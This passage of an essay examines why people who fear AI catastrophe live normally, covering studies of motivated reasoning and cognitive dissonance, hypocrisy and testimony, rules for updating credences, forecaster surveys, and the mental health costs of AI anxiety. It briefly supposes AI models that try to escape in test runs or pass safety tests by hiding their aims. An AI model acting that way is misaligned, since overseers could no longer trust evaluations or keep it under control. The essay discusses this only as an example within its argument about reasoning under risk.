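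The second study found a similar pattern for safety tests of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether released prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome figures again made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them more accurate. Wanting stricter regulation clearly affected accuracy only for reoffending, lowering it by up to 15 points when the figures were unwelcome. The results did not differ substantially by political ideology, age or education. Hemesath and Tepe also cite earlier studies in which people's political position explained little of what they wanted done about AI. They suggest that politicians had not yet said enough about AI for people to take cues from them, so party loyalty could matter more now that politicians discuss it often.

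This is better evidence than a list of possible motives, because the errors were predictable on both sides. Whether people liked or disliked AI, they misread figures comparing it with humans when those figures went against their attitude. It is less clear that wishes caused the errors. Someone who expects an AI to do badly may see the larger number beside the clerks and read no further. That could be belief bias, which can occur without any wish. Hemesath and Tepe also point out that participants may have doubted the data, in which case giving it less weight would be less irrational.

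The same mistake could easily happen with evidence about dangerous AI. Suppose an old model tried to escape in 20 of 1,000 test runs and a new one tried in 8 of 250. Ruth's colleague might see that attempts fell from 20 to 8 and feel reassured, although the rate rose from 2% to 3.2%. Ruth would probably calculate the rate, because the result would fit what she already thinks. If the rate had fallen while the number of attempts rose, she would be more likely than her colleague to stop before calculating it.

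The experiment can't show how much of the disagreement about extinction comes from such errors. Nobody can work out the chance of extinction from a table, so estimates of it can't be marked right or wrong, which probably leaves more room for bias than a calculation about parking permits does. But people who argue about AI risk for years have critics to point out their mistakes, while Hemesath and Tepe's participants answered alone and had little reason to check their answers.

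### Cognitive dissonance

The usual explanation of how people live with building something they fear is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Leon Festinger, the psychologist who proposed the theory in the 1950s, thought people try to relieve this discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts. Ruth thinks AI may kill everyone, and she knows she helps build it. Leaving her job would be hard, so the theory suggests she might lower her estimate of the danger instead.

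Psychologists have most often tested the theory by getting people to argue for something they oppose. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees might write an essay in favour of them, which conflicts with their opinion. Students who were ordered to write can blame the order, but those who were reminded that they could refuse have no such excuse and should feel more pressure to adopt the view they argued for. In a typical experiment from 1983, with only ten students in each group, this reminder had a very large effect (d = 2.40).

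Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). They recruited 4,898 people and included up to 3,822 in the main comparisons. Most laboratories asked about higher tuition fees. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that the university might look into. The table gives the average for each group.

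| | Wrote in favour, free to refuse | Wrote in favour, told to write | Wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier session | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who received the reminder felt freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing in favour of the policy had a small effect. Students who had freely chosen to do so supported the policy more than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26). On average, they were more favourable than about 60% of that comparison group, though still firmly against the policy.

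This could be a simpler kind of dissonance that depends on the conflict but not on the freedom to refuse. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted and uncomfortable. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt worst supported the policy least, which we wouldn't expect if discomfort had changed their minds. Perhaps the strongest opponents felt worst and also changed their views least. The students may also have persuaded themselves simply by thinking of good arguments.

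Critics of the replication pointed out that students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that people in that group reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, which psychologists had counted as support for the theory. Only four of the earlier experiments they list averaged more than 35 people per group. They accept that one failed method does not refute the whole theory, since researchers have tested it in other ways.

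They also warn that the theory could become impossible to refute. People can relieve dissonance by changing their opinion, but also by deciding that the matter is trivial or by blaming their discomfort on something else. Dissonance would explain Ruth lowering her 20%, but it would also explain her keeping it and saying that someone less careful would do her job worse. To test the theory on her, we would have to predict which she will do.

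The replication better supports a more modest claim about AI companies. If Ruth's manager asks her to write a public post about how safe their new model is, she may come to think it slightly safer, whether or not she was free to refuse. If she instead spends the afternoon preparing a talk on how AI could kill everyone, she may come to think that outcome more likely. Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions immediately after participants had written for at most five minutes, so we can't tell whether such effects last or add up over years of writing for one side.

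### When the world doesn't end

Dissonance is also the basis for the popular claim that believers become more fervent when their predictions fail. The claim comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When nothing happened, Martin announced that the group's goodness had saved the world, and her followers eagerly began to spread the news.

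Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly available research notes from Festinger's papers. Martin's followers had been looking for recruits for months. They had published her warnings in a magazine, planned a book and tried to convert visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come, and Kelly found no sign that Martin tried to spread the prophecy to the followers she later gathered.

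The researchers also helped to produce what they reported. Martin believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. She did not write the message saying that the world had been saved until he had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from space. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

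Kelly makes a strong case that the book is not reliable evidence that believers redoubled their efforts. He also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies either did not increase recruitment or reduced it. He is less convincing when he treats Martin as having simply recanted. She told a magazine editor that she had never really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. Both remarks sound like attempts to explain away the failure. Martin and the Laugheads seem to have dropped the date but kept the rest of their beliefs. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that they became more committed to UFOs in general, and he doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of dissonance.

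People who predict an AI catastrophe by a certain year might do the same. If Greg Colburn loses his bet with Caplan in 2030, he may say that the danger has only been delayed. That could be fair. If he expected catastrophe by 2030 because he thought superhuman AI would arrive in 2028, and it hasn't arrived, he has learnt that his timing was wrong but not much about whether such AI would be dangerous. If it arrived on time and harmed nobody, he should become much less worried about it. In that case, a sceptic who had said that no such system could exist before 2060 would also have to explain their mistake.

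## Which should give way when feeling and conduct disagree with the argument?

Ruth sleeps more soundly than her 20% estimate seems to warrant. She could lower the estimate or try to become more worried. Before doing either, she should ask whether the mismatch is evidence about AI. It is evidence only if she would be less likely to sleep well if the danger were real. If she would sleep well either way, because nothing in her office looks dangerous, the mismatch is evidence only about herself.

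### Checking an argument and trusting a speaker

If other people can check an argument, how the person making it lives doesn't affect whether it is sound. Ruth's claim that a model might pass its safety tests by hiding its aims is no less plausible because she has a pension. Scientific American points out that environmentalists who litter do not disprove environmentalism.

Most people can't check much of the case for AI risk. A newspaper reader who believes in the danger because Hinton has warned of it is relying on his word, and would have less reason to believe it if he didn't mean it. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, defends doubting the sincerity of people who don't follow their own advice. If a father who smokes tells his son not to, the son may reasonably doubt that his father means it, even though the father's habit doesn't make smoking any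 safer. People have little reason to defer to an authority who is insincere.

Aikin counts behaviour as hypocritical only if it is a habit, happens at about the same time as the advice, and takes place in similar circumstances. A vegetarian who gives in once and eats ribs is weak-willed, not insincere. A father who sends his child to bed at 7.30 can stay up later without hypocrisy, because adults need less sleep. Some complaints about AI leaders fail on the last condition. Amodei proposed that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and Anthropic released a model ten days later, when no such agreement existed. He would be a hypocrite in Aikin's sense if his competitors agreed to slow down and he then refused.

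Arguments also contain testimony. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a textbook chapter, argues that we often have to assess a claim together with the person making it. Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities, but a reader who knows little about AI has to take the 40% and the 65% partly on trust. If Carlsmith turned out not to believe his own figures, that reader should keep using his list of premises but distrust the numbers.

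In *You Don't Believe You!*, Bryan Caplan argues that hypocrisy is often a sign that people don't believe what they say, especially when the claim is factual rather than moral. Someone who says that everyone ought to be vegan but eats meat has probably just failed to live up to a principle, as most people sometimes do. Someone who says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier but eats meat probably doesn't believe it. A P(doom) is a factual claim, so by this rule an unchanged life should be strong evidence that someone doesn't believe the high figure they give.

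The rule works for vegan food because anyone who believed the claim would know at once what to eat. Caplan makes an exception for cases where the conflict between a view and behaviour is hard to discover, and most conflicts over AI are. Ruth would need the formula for saving, and a value for γ, to find out whether her pension conflicts with her 20%. It is fairer to apply the rule to Bloom's professor, who could easily see the conflict between a college fund and a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years.

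### How much an unchanged life should count

Suppose an expert tells a listener he sees a 50% chance of catastrophe within twenty years. She can't assess his reasons, but thinks it 80% likely that he means what he says. She then learns that he hasn't changed how he lives and is saving for old age as his neighbours do. Perhaps half of the people who sincerely believed in a 50% risk would live that way, out of habit or because their employers match their contributions, compared with 90% of people who didn't believe in it. The likelihood ratio is 50/90, or about 0.56, which lowers the odds that he means it from 4:1 to about 2.2:1. Her confidence in his sincerity therefore falls from 80% to 69%.

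Her estimate of the risk should fall by less. If she would put the risk at 30% on a sincere expert's word and at 5% without it, her estimate falls from 25% to about 22%.

These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends on how unlikely someone who meant the claim would be to live normally. If only 10% of people who really expected extinction within ten years would live normally, the listener's confidence that an expert meant it when he claimed to be 99% sure of extinction should fall from 80% to 31%. By contrast, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI eliminates all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. A researcher who meant a little over 10% could easily have an ordinary pension, so learning that he had one should barely change the listener's confidence that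 he meant it.

The same reasoning applies when conduct matches the stated view. Coxon's resignation makes it more likely that he meant his warning, but not that he is right, compared with an equally sincere and well-informed colleague who stayed.

### Reasons to listen to the gut

Ruth's calm may still deserve some weight. If years of watching models fail have taught her that engineers usually catch faults early, her 20% estimate may leave out something she knows. She could put this into words and check it. She might find that all her experience is with models too weak to hide anything, in which case it is a poor guide to the ones she fears.

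A feeling that something must be wrong can also protect people from clever arguments for strange conclusions. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them just as obviously correct, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped switching sides only when he read other cranks, whose theories contradicted each other, and found them equally persuasive. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should simply believe the professors.

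Alexander points out that this is good Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments in some field seem as convincing to a person as true ones, finding an argument convincing should not change her mind. Suppose Ruth's sceptical colleague starts with a 5% estimate that the danger of AI catastrophe is real. He thinks clever people would produce a convincing case for it 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Finding their case convincing should raise his estimate only to about 7%.

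This defence works less well for AI than for ancient history. Alexander uses it mainly in fields he knows little about, where he can rely on the experts, but Ruth and her colleague work on AI, and the experts disagree. He also notes that what sounds strange depends on the people around you, and that in some circles it would seem weird to doubt astrology. Ruth's friends may find it strange to put the risk at one in a thousand, in which case an instinct to reject strange opinions would lead her to keep her 20% estimate. Alexander accepts another drawback, that only people without this defence can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

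### Why Carlsmith trusts his gut less on this subject

Carlsmith used to treat his lack of fear as an important sign that the argument might be mistaken. He still thinks people should stop and wonder when their feelings or actions don't match what they say they believe, and that anyone who urges them to ignore their gut feelings may be trying to get past a useful defence. But he now gives less weight to feeling calm about AI.

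Carlsmith compares people who think about AI risk with young men leaving for war. Surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, a recruit might say that the trenches will be horrible and that he will probably see friends die. He may believe this and still feel nothing like what he will feel when he gets there. The researcher Katja Grace similarly says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Carlsmith's other comparison is with a person's own death. Everyone knows they will die, but some people feel it only when a doctor shows them the scans, and their earlier calm was not evidence that they would live for ever.

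The comparisons with war and death show that people often feel calm about a real danger before they meet it. They can't show that AI is a real danger, because they only cover dangers already known to be real. Suppose Ruth would have a 90% chance of feeling calm if a catastrophe were coming and a 95% chance if it weren't. Her calm should then lower her estimate of the risk from 20% to about 19%. The comparison with death also favours the argument for AI risk too much, because people dispute AI risk but nobody disputes that people die.

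A feeling is not always more accurate when the danger is close. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane. He should not raise his estimate beforehand, because he has good reason to distrust his later one. On AI, Carlsmith would generally trust his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen far more evidence by then. So if he can predict that he would be frightened by a system he already expects someone to build, he should be more worried now.

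### What today's credence implies about tomorrow's

Let p be Ruth's credence in a catastrophe today, and Q her credence at some later date, which she doesn't yet know. If she revises her beliefs correctly as evidence comes in, then

p = E[Q]

where E[Q] is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks it equally likely that next year's news will move her to 30% or to 10%, she should be at 20% now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Ideal forecasts of any event behave in this way, according to Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, who use the property to check and improve models that predict the winners of basketball games.

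This limits how much more worried she can expect to become. Let a be the chance that her credence reaches k times its present value. Credences can't be negative, so these cases alone contribute at least a × kp to the average. The whole average is only p, so a × kp can't be more than p, and therefore

a ≤ 1/k

The same limit applies to the chance that she ever reaches that level. To see this, let Q be her credence on the day she first reaches it, or her final credence if she never does.

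Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Very low estimates imply much more confidence than people may notice. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, which he later thought too high. Anyone who holds that estimate should give at most one chance in 50,000 that it will ever reach 1%, even after seeing AI systems and expert warnings that nobody has yet imagined. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

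A rational person may be able to predict which way her credence will move, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. In 2023 Carlsmith imagined someone who thought there was an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, would be "scary smart". If it was, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it wasn't, at 10%. Her credence before the release should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. She should therefore think it 80% likely that her credence will rise. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper about whether language models revise their beliefs rationally, states the averaging formula correctly but goes too far in adding that the direction of a change should not be predictable from the starting credence alone.

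| What she learns | Chance | New credence | Change | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is scary smart | 80% | 50% | +8 points | +6.4 |
| It isn't | 20% | 10% | −32 points | −6.4 |

She can't expect to become more worried on average, because if her possible later credences averaged 45%, she would already have reason to say 45%. She can still be 80% sure that she is about to become more worried, as long as a less likely but larger fall would balance the likely small rise.

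Carlsmith thinks people often go wrong by not imagining the likely outcome properly. Suppose someone says that she would be at 20% if the model were scary smart and at 10% otherwise, so she gives 18% today. When the frightening model arrives, she jumps to 50%. Before the release, she would happily have agreed to sell, for $30 if the model proved scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe, because she expected it to be worth $20 to her. Once she has seen the model, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 and has to sell it at a loss. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

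Even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith takes from Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that, if there is one, it would be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%, though they would still expect to live.

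Such steps can add up. Suppose Ruth's colleague thinks each of the next five major AI models has an 80% chance of showing that progress is continuing. He would put the risk at zero if progress stalled and at 15% if it continued through all five. His estimate today should be about 5%. Each model that shows continued progress raises it, to 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and finally 15%. He has a 33% chance of seeing all five rises, which is as high as the limit allows for an estimate that triples. An onlooker who saw him become more worried five times in a row couldn't conclude that he had been careless.

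Carlsmith warns against applying the limit too strictly to real people. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40, because she had never thought much about the number, not because she received astonishing evidence. He says that when an old estimate was too low, it is better to admit the mistake than to hold down the new one for consistency. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive and about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety once such systems existed. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. Under the limit, he should have given such an increase at most a 50% chance in 2021. He thinks he may have received new evidence, or may just have been wrong.

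Moods like those that helped move Carlsmith's estimate between 1% and 10% fit the theory less well. Someone whose estimate is 1% should see at most a 9% chance that it will rise to 10% and then fall back to 1%, and less than a 1% chance that this will happen twice. Someone whose estimate does this every few weeks is not simply following the evidence. Grace suggests that people can keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, so they give different numbers on different days. If so, Ruth should probably average several days' answers before deciding what she thinks.

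### Forecasts that moved in 2025 and 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the best recent evidence on whether forecasters made this kind of mistake as AI improved. The institute asked a panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Among members of the public it rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

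These changes are small. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more. The question was also about the size of AI's impact, so someone who moved to level 10 may expect a cure for ageing instead of a catastrophe. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

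Even a large shift in a group would not prove that its members reasoned badly. They see much the same news, so one real surprise can rightly move hundreds of them in the same direction. They may also be like the people in the boat, who become more worried in the most likely case without any surprise. A median can also move while the average stays the same. If three forecasters put a risk at 5%, 10% and 30%, and later at 5%, 15% and 25%, the median rises from 10% to 15% but the average is still 15%.

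The institute's panel also made forecasts that can soon be checked. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took human experts 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. If the final figure is far above 3.4 hours, the experts will have underestimated progress, but this would still be one shared error about one trend. Forecasters whose estimates are too low year after year have less excuse, because they could have noticed the pattern and adjusted.

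Researchers can test for such errors over many questions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that if someone updates correctly, the expected movement in her beliefs equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Movement is the square of the change in her credence, and uncertainty is her credence multiplied by one minus itself. In Carlsmith's example, uncertainty starts at 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436 and falls on average to 0.218, a fall of 0.0256. The expected movement is the same, since 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. If forecasters' beliefs move much more than their uncertainty falls, averaged over many questions, they are overreacting to the news.

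This test needs many forecasts, so nobody can run it on a single person's P(doom). The institute could instead ask panellists what they expect their answer to be, on average, in a year. Anyone who expected a higher number than they give today would have a reason to raise today's number immediately. We also can't apply the limit to people who state no number. Ghaffary reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. That sounds like a change of mind, but we don't know how large it was or whether he expected it.

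### The costs of making the gut agree

Trying to feel the danger can do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student replies to Carlsmith by describing what happened when the prospect of death and the risk from AI began to feel real. The student became depressed, lost much of the motivation to work, thought less clearly and postponed exams. Concern for other people gave way to a wish for self-preservation, and a university group that the student ran suffered. The student saw some benefits, including a closer look at the arguments about AI, but thought they were small and outweighed by the harm.

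This is one person's experience, and the student gives reasons it may not be typical. They had a history of obsessive rumination and were having other difficulties at the time. The fear of death began at the same time as the fear of AI, so we can't tell which did more damage. The student had also always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, and so had little to gain from feeling them. Carlsmith replied that how to treat one's gut feelings in order to be accurate and how to treat them in order to stay healthy are separate questions, and that people should attend to both.

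A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder described something similar in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an October 2026 article about AI and depression. She thought about AI almost constantly for days after reading predictions of doom and learning that people used AI to make sexual images of others without consent. Her therapist helped by reminding her that she couldn't control some things. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, says she now regularly discusses fears about AI during her working day, according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. In CBS News's *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), two therapists advise anxious people to limit how much they read about AI.

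On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, discussed with Rodriguez (2026) his team's survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Each question received between about 60 and 110 answers. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 54% anxiety or worry. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29%) or a fear of death (22%). About half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations, also reports seeing a fair amount of burnout.

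Not all of these problems can be attributed to thinking about extinction. The survey had no comparison group, people with problems may have been more likely to answer, and it covered several causes. Most of the top complaints also occur in other demanding jobs. In an international survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last a few months, so, like postdocs, they have to keep applying for their next position.

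Ruth can keep her current estimate of the risk consistent with the estimates she expects to hold later without making herself afraid. She could describe on paper the most capable model she expects to see by 2030, write down how high she would then put the risk, and do the same for a future in which progress stalls. If the average, weighted by how likely she thinks each future is, came to 35%, she should raise her current 20% or explain which of the new figures she distrusts. She could then decide what the number means for her job.
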